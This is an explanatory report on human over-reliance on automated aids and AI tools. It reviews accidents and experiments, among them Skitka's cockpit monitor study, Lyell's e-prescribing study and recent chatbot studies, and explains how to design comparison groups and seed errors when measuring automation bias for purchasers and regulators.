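# Experiments that show over-reliance on automated systems, and how to convey their results to purchasers and regulators

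## What over-reliance on automated systems is

Over-reliance on an automated system is a human error in which a person follows the system's output, or leaves the checking to the system, and so makes a worse decision than the other available information allowed. The system may be a cockpit monitor, a diagnostic program or a chatbot. In this report, an "aid" is any automated system that gives a person an alert, a recommendation or an answer, and the "reviewer" is the person who uses the aid and makes or approves the decision.

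On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, none of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but damage and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

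About 52 minutes out of port, the GPS receiver's antenna cable had come apart, and the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed, heading and elapsed time. The NTSB found that the autopilot could not detect the change and no longer corrected for wind, current or sea.

The officers could have found this out from the ship's receiver for Loran-C, a network of land-based radio beacons, which the NTSB expected to be reasonably accurate in those waters. Shortly before the grounding, a lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead". The second officer acknowledged the report but took no action, according to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*. The ship also had a depth alarm, but it did not sound over the shoals because nobody had reset it from zero to three metres on leaving Bermuda, according to Professional Mariner's *Automated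 out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*. The NTSB named the officers' over-reliance on the automated features of the bridge as the probable cause. It also criticised the training standards for such crews, the design of the equipment and the layout of the displays.

### Seven terms

Accounts of such accidents tend not to distinguish between what people believe about an automated aid, how closely they watch it, and what they do with its output. Researchers use the following terms to separate the three.

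| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Following an aid, or leaving the checking to it, where this makes the decision worse than the reviewer's other information allowed | A driver follows the satnav into a street past a sign that says it is closed |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting an aid's output where following it would have made the decision better | A driver ignores a correct traffic warning and spends an hour in the jam |
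| Over-trust | Believing an aid to be more reliable than it is | A walker is sure that a phone app never mistakes a mushroom, but has never eaten one on the strength of it |
| Automation bias | The tendency to use an aid's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information | A visitor asks a chatbot for a museum's opening hours and never looks at the museum's website |
| Complacency | Watching an aid less closely than its chance of failure warrants, usually while busy with something else | A parent cooking dinner stops glancing at the baby monitor, and its battery runs out |
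| Omission error | Missing a problem because the aid did not flag it | A letter goes out with "form" for "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it |
| Commission error | Acting on an aid's wrong output although other available information contradicts it | A writer accepts the spell-checker's version of a colleague's surname with the colleague's card on the desk |

Complacency and automation bias are tendencies that can persist for years without causing harm if the aid never fails. In their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated the two as overlapping. Complacency describes how people watch a system that runs by itself, and automation bias describes how they use its advice. Attention plays a central part in both.

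The distinction between omission and commission errors comes from 1990s research on cockpit aids, including a NASA-funded flight-task experiment. Both kinds of error can occur in one accident. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* missed the loss of the GPS signal, which the autopilot did not alert them to, and then held their course after the lookout reported broken water.

A recent commission error involved a chatbot. In October 2025, before a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv, West Midlands Police sent a written report to the group that advises Birmingham City Council on safety at sports grounds. The report cited an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United, which never took place. One interviewee told the chief inspector of constabulary that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’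 contributions to safety advisory groups*). Checking a list of the season's fixtures would have exposed the error. The invented match did not cause the group's much-criticised advice to shut out the visiting fans, because the group had given that advice eight days before the date of the report. But in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), Parliament's Home Affairs Committee concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence" on the information it received, some of which was false and generated by AI.

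### Trust, reliance and sensible reliance

Rejecting a good aid also does harm. In a 1997 paper that set much of the field's vocabulary, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which result when designers overlook how rare the condition they want to detect is. Suppose that one case in 1,000 is dangerous, and that an alarm catches 99 per cent of the dangerous cases but also goes off in 1 per cent of the safe ones. In 1,000 cases it will sound about once for a real danger and ten times falsely. An operator may understandably learn to ignore such an alarm, and will then ignore it when the danger is real.

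People's trust in an automated aid can differ from their reliance on it. Lee and See's widely used account, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust is the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It influences whether the person intends to rely on the automation, but circumstances also affect whether he or she does. An operator who trusts an autopilot may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves, while a tired operator may rely on a system that he or she does not much trust. Lee and See called trust "calibrated" when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities is over-trust, which can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them is distrust, which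 can lead to disuse. In paper mills, for example, some operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their benefits.

An experimenter cannot measure over-reliance with a questionnaire about trust. In a study that Lee and See discuss, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured people's general inclination to trust automation on a "complacency" scale and then gave them an automated system to monitor. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores detected 53.4 per cent of its failures and people with low scores detected 18.7 per cent, the reverse of what the scale's name suggests.

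Following an aid that turns out to be wrong is over-reliance only if the reviewer had information showing that it was wrong, or could have got it with reasonable effort. If an aid is right in 95 cases out of 100 and a reviewer working alone is right in 80, the reviewer does best to follow the aid whenever nothing in the case suggests that it is wrong, because overruling it on a hunch will mostly replace right answers with wrong ones. The effort matters because a reviewer who redoes all 100 cases by hand gains nothing from the aid. The *Royal Majesty* case is easy to judge because the check took little effort and the stakes were high.

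Recent experiments show that AI support can improve people's overall accuracy while leading them to accept some of its errors. Aubreville (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, once alone and once with AI support. The support improved their results overall, but it also produced automation bias, defined as giving up a correct first judgement for wrong advice, at a rate of 7 per cent. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks that resemble the oversight of AI systems. With AI assistance, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. This can happen because people may gain more from adopting a good aid's right answers than they lose from accepting its wrong ones. A purchaser who has seen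 only the overall accuracy figure cannot detect that loss.

### Why people over-rely

Parasuraman and Manzey attribute over-reliance mainly to how people divide their attention. People monitor an automated system worst when they have other tasks to do, and they give the least attention to the task that seems to run itself. Both experts and novices do this, and simple practice does not prevent it. Dividing attention this way is efficient as long as the aid works. Even people who look at the right display may fail to take in information that contradicts the aid.

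Aubreville's experiment only partly supported the expectation that time pressure makes over-reliance worse. Experts under time pressure did not give in to wrong AI advice more often, but their performance appeared to suffer more when they relied on the AI. With only 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase in how often they gave in.

The aid's answer also works as a mental shortcut, because it is immediate, usually good, and spares the reviewer the work of gathering and weighing evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 30 countries and international organisations support with expert advice, cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Those who viewed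 AI favourably were also less likely to correct wrong suggestions, but the experiment did not assign these attitudes, so this second result is an association whose cause is unknown.

A related shortcut is anchoring, in which the first number a person sees pulls their final estimate towards it. Aubreville found that the AI's figure had a moderate pull on experts' estimates, which grew stronger under time pressure. Good advice should have some pull, and the experts did better with the AI than without it. Anchoring becomes over-reliance when the pull is just as strong for bad advice that the expert could have recognised as bad.

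Over-reliance may also come from a sense of shared responsibility. People often try less hard in a group because each member counts on the others, and Parasuraman and Manzey suggested that a reviewer may treat an aid as another member of the team. The West Midlands case looks like an example, since senior officers repeated claims that nobody had properly checked, and the commander in charge of intelligence took no part in preparing the report. But Cooke put forward a different explanation, that the force showed confirmation bias by favouring whatever agreed with the view it had already formed of the visiting fans. If so, the officers might have accepted the same claims from a newspaper. An inquiry into a single case can seldom separate such explanations, but an experimenter can give two groups the same false claim and tell only one that it comes from an AI.

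Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with AI tools. They cite studies of medical diagnosis, and one in which people who wrote with a chatbot shifted their own opinions towards those it suggested. The size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. Few studies follow users for long, and outside researchers have little access to records of how people use these systems at work.

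One long-term worry is that reviewers will lose skill. In one clinical study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided had fallen by about 6 per cent three months after AI support was introduced. Loss of skill differs from over-reliance but contributes to it, because a reviewer with weaker judgement is less able to recognise a wrong answer.

### Who buys, who uses and who regulates

The person who follows an aid's wrong output rarely chose the aid. The **purchaser** is the person or body that decides whether to buy it. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the **provider**, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the **deployer**, which uses it. A hospital that runs a diagnostic program is a deployer, and the radiologist who reads the scans is the reviewer. A **regulator** is a public body that writes or enforces the rules for how providers sell aids and deployers use them.

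The organisation that buys an automated system may not be the one that acts on its output. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, for bank fraud after facial recognition software identified her as a possible suspect. The software belonged to police in neighbouring West Fargo, who passed the result on, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). Fargo's police chief said his own department would not have allowed its use. Lipps went to jail, and the case ended only after her lawyer produced bank records of purchases in Tennessee at the time of the alleged fraud in North Dakota. The chief apologised for mistakes in the case and announced new rules on facial recognition, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

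Purchasers and deployers influence over-reliance before any reviewer opens a case. Parasuraman and Riley used the word "abuse" for automation that designers build and managers install without due regard for how people will perform alongside it. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do, which encourages both misuse and disuse. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the US Navy's AEGIS combat system. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways, and that their choices of doctrine, training and procedure can build in automation bias.

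Many purchases and laws rely on a human reviewer to notice and correct an automated aid's errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that governance frameworks require people who use high-risk AI to keep meaningful control and make the final decision, although having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. It argues that hardly anyone asks whether adequate oversight of a given system is possible at all. This is a position paper, but the assumption it disputes, that reviewers catch most of an aid's mistakes, is a factual one.

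Everyday records cannot show how often reviewers miss an automated aid's mistakes, because a mistake that nobody catches usually leaves no trace. Accident reports describe a voyage on which a ship's officers should have doubted the GPS, but leave out the many on which officers were right to follow it. An experimenter can avoid both problems by planting mistakes, known as **seeded errors**, in the aid's output and counting how many the reviewers let through. If they let few through, the purchaser has evidence that human review is an effective safeguard, which most buyers take on faith.

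## Choosing what to compare the aided group with

The number of errors people make with an aid is weak evidence of over-reliance unless we also know how often they make errors on the same cases without it. The cases an aid gets wrong are often hard for humans too, so people would have made some of those mistakes alone.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Participants saw a verdict from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in some rounds and no verdict in one round. When the verdict was wrong, the tutors who saw it gave the wrong answer 66 per cent of the time, and the online group 75.5 per cent. With no AI, the tutors were wrong on such items 51.6 per cent of the time and the online group 53.6 per cent, so the wrong verdicts added about 14 percentage points for the tutors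 and 22 for the online group. The error rates with AI would overstate over-reliance if reported alone, because each item had only two possible answers, and a person who made the mistake independently gave the same answer as one who followed the model.

Experimenters have four main comparisons to choose from, and each answers a different question.

| Compare the aided group with | The difference shows | It leaves open |
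|---|---|---|
| People who have no aid | What having the aid does to decisions, good and bad | Whether people defer to a machine in particular |
| People whose aid makes no errors | What the aid's errors cost | Whether people would do better with no aid |
| People who see the same output under a human's name | How much the source matters | Whether the output itself makes decisions worse |
| The same people before they see the advice | Which answers the advice changed | How they would have worked with the advice in view from the start |

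### No aid

Linda Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates on a desktop flight simulator. Each student flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They focused mostly on keeping a moving target centred with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. The eight trials included 100 such events, and Skitka varied the order of the trials so that order could not explain the result.

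Some of the students had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. The others had only the map and the gauges. The monitor was right on 88 events, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong directive on the other six. The students who used it knew that it could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

The aided group missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to flag, while the no-aid group missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of its members followed all six. Over all 100 events, however, the aided group did better than the no-aid group.

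| Events | Number | Aided group, average correct | No-aid group, average correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Monitor silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Monitor gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

(The two middle rows follow by subtraction from Skitka's error counts and totals.)

Both findings hold because the monitor was right far more often than it was wrong. The aided group gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the monitor handled well and lost about six on the other 12, which left it five ahead. On average, the group gained about 0.13 of a correct response from each correct prompt and lost about 0.52 from each failure. At those rates, the advantage would disappear if the monitor failed on one event in five instead of roughly one in eight. This calculation assumes that people would rely just as heavily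 on a worse monitor, which they might not, and that all events are equally important. A purchaser whose unflagged events are engine fires could reasonably reject a monitor with these scores.

On average, the aided students underestimated the monitor's reliability, so they did not over-trust it. They estimated it to be 81 or 82 per cent reliable, when it was 94 per cent reliable both in announcing events and in giving directives. The monitor also did not free their attention for the joystick, since the two groups did not differ significantly at tracking the target.

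The discussion in Skitka's report puts the aided group's accuracy on the six unflagged events at 65 per cent, and the catalogue abstract of *Automation* repeats this. But the group missed a mean of 2.44 of the six events, which is an accuracy of about 59 per cent. The means are more reliable because they agree with the overall totals. The students also followed 65 per cent of the wrong directives, so the discussion may give that figure by mistake.

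Skitka also scored the two kinds of event by different rules. An unflagged event counted as missed only if the student did nothing, so even pressing the wrong button counted as noticing. On the 88 ordinary events, only a correct response counted. This may be why the no-aid group scored 97 per cent on the unflagged events and only about 82 per cent on the ordinary ones, although it received no prompts on either. An experimenter should score both kinds of event by the same rule.

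Readers of the journal article could easily have missed the aid's benefit. The abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports that participants without the aid "out-performed their counterparts" on a monitoring task, then describes the errors of those who had it. It does not mention that the aided group scored better overall. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reported the same half of the result to the industry. In its account, aided students missed 41 per cent of the unflagged events, compared with 3 per cent for unaided students, and followed 65 per cent of the false prompts. These figures are correct, but an airline manager who read only them would conclude that the aid made people worse at the whole job.

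No-aid comparisons with recent AI models have given mixed results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people on questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though chance could explain the smaller rise. People were not good at catching the model's errors, but there is no sign that its help lowered their accuracy on the questions it got wrong. Showing two answers may have helped, because the second could be right when the first was wrong.

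Other kinds of AI help did make people perform worse. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compares nine kinds of assistance with a single unassisted baseline. When the model was wrong, raters who saw its judgements with either its confidence or its evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than the baseline. In the worst case, their odds of giving the right label fell by about half. For raters who saw only the overall judgement, or no judgement, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Without the unassisted baseline, an experimenter could have ranked the nine kinds but not identified which ones did harm.

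A comparison with an unaided group can also show no average difference. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve the average performance of professional radiologists, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. The same result could occur if people followed an aid into errors that cancelled its benefits. To distinguish between these explanations, the experimenter has to report the cases the aid got right separately from those it got wrong.

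The no-aid comparison also has a limitation, which Skitka acknowledged. The no-aid group received no wrong directives, so the 3.92 that students with the aid followed have no real counterpart in that group. One solution is to give the comparison group an older tool. In a separate cockpit study that Aviation Today mentions, 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists. Another solution is to choose a task in which unaided people can make the same mistake, such as prescribing medicines.

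### An aid that makes no errors

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) compared faulty alerts with no alerts and with correct alerts. They gave 120 medical students, all in the last two years of their degree, the histories of nine patients and a simulated prescribing program. Each patient's list of medicines included one that would harm that patient. For three patients, the program gave no alerts. For another three, it warned only against the harmful medicine. For the remaining three, it gave no warning about the harmful medicine and warned against a safe one. The students knew that alerts were occasionally wrong, and they could look up any medicine in a drug reference inside the program.

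The students missed the harmful medicine in 49.1 per cent of cases without alerts, 8.3 per cent with correct alerts and 77.8 per cent with faulty ones. Someone who tested only correct and faulty alerts would report that the faults raised the rate of missed errors by almost 70 points. About 41 of those points are the help the students lost when the alerts were faulty. The other 29 are harm, because they measure how much worse the students did than with no alerts. Only this harm is evidence of over-reliance.

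Lyell and colleagues also had a baseline for commission errors, because students could leave out a safe medicine even without an alert. Students wrongly withheld a safe medicine in 7.4 per cent of cases without alerts, and in 64.3 per cent when a false alert warned against it.

In their abstract, they give percentage-point differences as percentages. For example, they write that correct alerts reduced omission errors in the simplest cases by 38.3 per cent. The rate fell from 45.8 to 7.5 per cent, which is a drop of 38.3 percentage points, or 84 per cent in relative terms.

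An error-free aid is still a useful comparison for a purchaser who has already decided to buy some aid and wants to know what a more accurate version would be worth. It can also reveal faults unrelated to the aid's accuracy. Even when alerts were correct, 8.3 per cent of harmful medicines got through because students overrode the warning, which might be due to poor wording or a habit of clicking alerts away. But a real product will make errors, and a trial that compares it only with a perfect version of itself cannot show whether its users would be better off without it.

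### The same output under a human's name

People might follow a colleague's bad advice as readily as a computer's. To find out, an experimenter can change nothing except the stated source.

In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) randomly told 1,339 teachers in Greece that a proposed score came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, with each of its five answers marked correct or incorrect. The proposed score was always 5 out of 10, and it was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four answers right and deserved 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right and deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

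When the proposed score was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI ended up 1.586 points from the fair grade on average, against 1.386 for those who believed it came from a colleague. The raw difference is 0.2 points, or 14 per cent. The headline figure of 22 per cent comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as their county and subject. With that adjustment, the difference is about 0.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. The effect is modest by either figure. A teacher who kept the 5 would have been three points out, so both groups corrected about half of the error on average.

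When the proposed score was too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference. Teachers' final grades were 1.81 points from the fair grade with the AI label and 1.93 with the human one. The confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. But when the researchers analysed the harsh and lenient versions together, the label's effect differed significantly between them. So these teachers were more willing to accept unfairly strict scores from a machine than unfairly generous ones.

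Goulas and colleagues attribute the harsh result mainly to teachers' belief in the algorithm's ability. The evidence for this is weak, because they asked about ability only after the teachers had graded, and the teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the human grader in both versions.

A label comparison isolates deference to the source because everything else is the same for both groups. Anchoring and the wish to save effort can operate whether the score comes from a colleague or a computer, so their effects cancel out when one group's result is subtracted from the other's. For the same reason, the comparison cannot measure the total effect of having an aid. No teacher graded the exercise without a proposed score, so nobody can tell how much of the 1.386-point error under the human label came from seeing a 5. If every teacher in both groups had kept the wrong score, the difference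 between the labels would have been zero despite complete over-reliance.

The result also depends on what the AI is compared with. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection, followed by a diagnostic result. Some physicians learned that the result came from an AI and others that it came from a dipstick, a urine test they commonly use. Although the two were equally accurate, physicians changed their beliefs 41 per cent less in response to the AI. The Greek teachers, by contrast, gave the AI label more weight in one situation. The studies differ in too many ways to show why, but people have more reason to trust a familiar test than an unnamed colleague. An experimenter should compare the aid with the source it would replace in practice.

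### The same person, before and after the advice

Comparing groups gives averages but does not show which individual decisions the aid changed. To find out, an experimenter can ask each participant to answer, show the advice, and let the participant answer again. Huang and colleagues did this as well, which let them measure changes in belief. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the approach to research on human advice, where psychologists call it the judge-advisor framework.

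*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four outcomes for cases in which a person's first answer and the advice disagree and one of them is right. Someone who first answers correctly and then receives wrong advice can keep the answer or give it up, which is over-reliance. Someone who first answers incorrectly and then receives right advice can adopt the advice or reject it, which is under-reliance. Aubreville's figure for automation bias among pathology experts rests on this kind of comparison between a person's answers before and after advice. A no-aid group cannot supply such a figure, because it doesn't show what a particular aided person would have answered alone.

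But asking for a first answer can change the behaviour the experimenter wants to measure. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis first, then saw the assessment and could revise.

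Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start reported 71 per cent of the findings that it flagged, and those who answered before seeing it reported 65 per cent. Among the findings with the clearest right answers, those who answered first were accurate 66 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 per cent for the other group, and 94 per cent of the time when it was right, compared with 96 per cent. With so few participants, these gaps are no more than suggestive. It is more striking that those who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and kept their own view in about 95 per cent of the cases where it conflicted with the AI's.

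People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, whatever they think of the advice. If a hospital plans to show the AI's assessment alongside the X-ray, a before-and-after trial will probably underestimate how often its radiologists accept the AI's mistakes. For the same reason, some designers make users give their own answer first to reduce over-reliance.

The method also fails to capture much of what went wrong in Skitka's simulator, where students missed events because they left the watching to the monitor. A person who has to answer before seeing any advice has already done the watching, so the experiment removes the temptation it is supposed to study. Before-and-after answers show how far people abandon a judgement they have already made when they see advice, but don't show how far having advice stops people from making a judgement in the first place.

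Some people will also change their minds on a second look without any advice. To allow for this, an experimenter can have another group answer twice with no advice in between, and subtract its rate of change. The first answers are also an imperfect substitute for those of a no-aid group, because people who know that advice is coming may look less carefully. The safest design for a purchaser therefore randomly assigns people to work with or without the aid, and shows the aid's output when it would appear in real use. If the purchaser also needs to know which answers the advice changes, a third group can answer before and after seeing it.

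## Making the system wrong

After choosing a comparison group, an experimenter needs an aid that makes mistakes. A good product makes too few mistakes for a short trial, and nobody knows in advance when they will occur. Experimenters therefore script the errors of a simulated aid, give a real model questions it tends to get wrong, or collect wrong answers beforehand and present them as the aid's answers.

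### Sources of wrong output

Scripting the errors gives researchers the most control. Skitka's cockpit monitor and Lyell's prescribing program failed only where the researchers had decided they should, so every participant faced the same failures and the right answer was always known. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) added scripted errors to a real system. Twelve experts scored 12 teaching videos, then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons and could revise their own. The researchers had changed up to three of the AI's ten scores for each video, by at least two points on a five-point scale. However, experimenters plant the mistakes they can imagine, and a real product may make different ones.

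For this reason, Rosbach and colleagues used a working model in *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experiment with pathology experts. The model had learned to recognise tumour cells from one collection of images, and the experts used it on images from that collection and two others. About half of its results were highly accurate and the rest contained substantial errors, as might happen in a hospital whose slides differ from the training data. Xu and colleagues got real errors by picking 122 questions on which their model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong.

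But a real model's errors tend to fall on hard questions, so a trial that uses them has particular need of a no-aid group.

With prepared answers, the experimenter can record a real model's mistakes, check each one, and show them to every participant without delays or crashes. However, participants can't ask follow-up questions, which is how many people would test a chatbot's answer.

### A chatbot with hidden instructions

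Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used a live chatbot but still controlled its errors. Their participants worked on seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind but a little thought shows it is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

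The survey page included a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which participants could consult or ignore. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those without it solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. The puzzles it got wrong were chosen at random, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap.

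People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 79.8 per cent of the time. This figure overstates its influence, because many people give the same tempting wrong answer without help. A better measure is the drop in accuracy of 14 percentage points from the no-aid group, but this includes the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If an unopened chat had no effect, accuracy dropped by about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted it.

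Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of its answers were wrong. Some of that extra confidence was justified, because people with the chatbot solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles when averaged over both kinds, slightly more than people without it.

In a further experiment with 485 participants, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy but made little difference to how often people who asked for advice followed it when it was wrong (72 per cent with the limit, 75 without). In another, with 450 participants, a bonus for right answers combined with immediate feedback raised the rate at which people overruled wrong advice from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. The same people received both, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped, and few real users learn within seconds that their aid has misled them.

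### Film questions that a model gets wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered the same six questions and could always decline to answer. Some could get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model made by StepFun. The researchers wanted the model to be wrong almost every time, so they asked about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People seldom write such details down, and language models learn mostly from text.

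In the first experiment, the model answered live and failed to respond to about 10 per cent of requests. Those failures were too few to explain the result, but a participant who asks for advice and gets none belongs in neither group. From the second experiment on, participants instead saw one of three answers the model had given to the same question in the first experiment. In the last three experiments, the researchers also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, with no deduction for declining to answer.

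| Experiment | People | Advice | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI / with AI | Correct, without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | Live, on request | No | 36% / 6% | – |
| 1b | 310 | Prepared, on request | No | 44% / 3% | – |
| 2 | 812 | Prepared, on request | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| | | | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| 3 | 843 | Prepared, on request | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
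| | | | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| 4 | 853 | Prepared, always shown | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| | | | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

Experiment 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, confidence averaged 29.6 among people without AI and 75.9 among people with it. With payment, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

The drop in correct answers is the clearest evidence of over-reliance. Without payment, accuracy averaged 27.5 per cent in the groups without AI and 9.2 per cent in the groups with it. Access was assigned at random, so the advice must have led people to answer wrongly where they would have been right alone.

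The drop in "I don't know" answers is harder to interpret. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants did not know that. Since a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, a person who thought the chatbot was right more than half the time would expect to earn more by giving its answer than by saying "I don't know". That person may have trusted the chatbot too much, but if they had no idea what vehicle a character drives, they had no information that contradicted it.

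Payment made people more careful. They asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 in experiment 2, and on 4.53 instead of 5.27 in experiment 3. Their accuracy with AI rose in all three experiments. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that payment would lead more people to say "I don't know" and that access to AI would weaken this effect. Payment clearly raised the rate of "I don't know" answers in experiment 3, raised it only among people with AI in experiment 4, and had no detectable effect on it in experiment 2. None of the three experiments showed that access to AI significantly weakened the effect.

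Some of the prepared answers were correct. One gave the team's kit as white with blue trim and another gave a cartoon turtle as green, and the paper's answer key accepts "white" and "green". Someone who copied every prepared answer could therefore score about 11 per cent. The unpaid groups with AI scored roughly the same, so their few correct answers may also have come from the model. An experimenter should check every prepared answer against the marking scheme before the trial begins.

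When Marcoccia and colleagues asked three better-known models the same questions in July 2026, all three got the vehicle question wrong but answered most of the others correctly. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the six right by the paper's answer key. The experiments still show how people respond to a confident wrong answer, but not how often users of a current chatbot will get one.

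An experiment that depends on a live model's mistakes is also hard to repeat, because an updated model may no longer make them. The experimenter should save the exact outputs, with the model's version and the date, so that other researchers can show them to new participants. Better models create another problem in online experiments, because participants can ask a chatbot in another window for the answer. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether any participants did this.

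### Errors that a reviewer could have caught

A reviewer who misses an error that nobody could have detected, such as a wrong date of birth when there is no document to check it against, has not shown over-reliance. Counting such misses as failures would make any group of reviewers look careless.

Dong and colleagues kept only the planted errors that an expert could verify from the video itself. They dropped 8 of the original 34 because the experts had no clear consensus on the right score or because spotting the error took outside knowledge.

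Even among errors that people can detect, which one the experimenter plants can determine the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with some knowledge of Python programming completed six tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the requirements, inspect the code and run their own tests.

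The participants fixed 28 of 71 defects. The rate ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, so an experimenter who had used only one of those tasks would have reported either near-total over-reliance or very little. The rate also varied with skill, from 17 per cent among the six beginners to 57 per cent among the seven advanced programmers. A beginner who missed a defect may have looked for it and not recognised it, rather than trusted the system.

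A pilot can separate lack of skill from lack of checking. People similar to the intended users see the same outputs as in the main trial, but are told that each contains an error. The experimenter can drop the errors that hardly anyone finds. For the rest, the pilot's detection rate minus the main trial's shows how much people miss because they are not looking.

Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that participants had not looked hard enough for defects. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, although fixing a defect takes time. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

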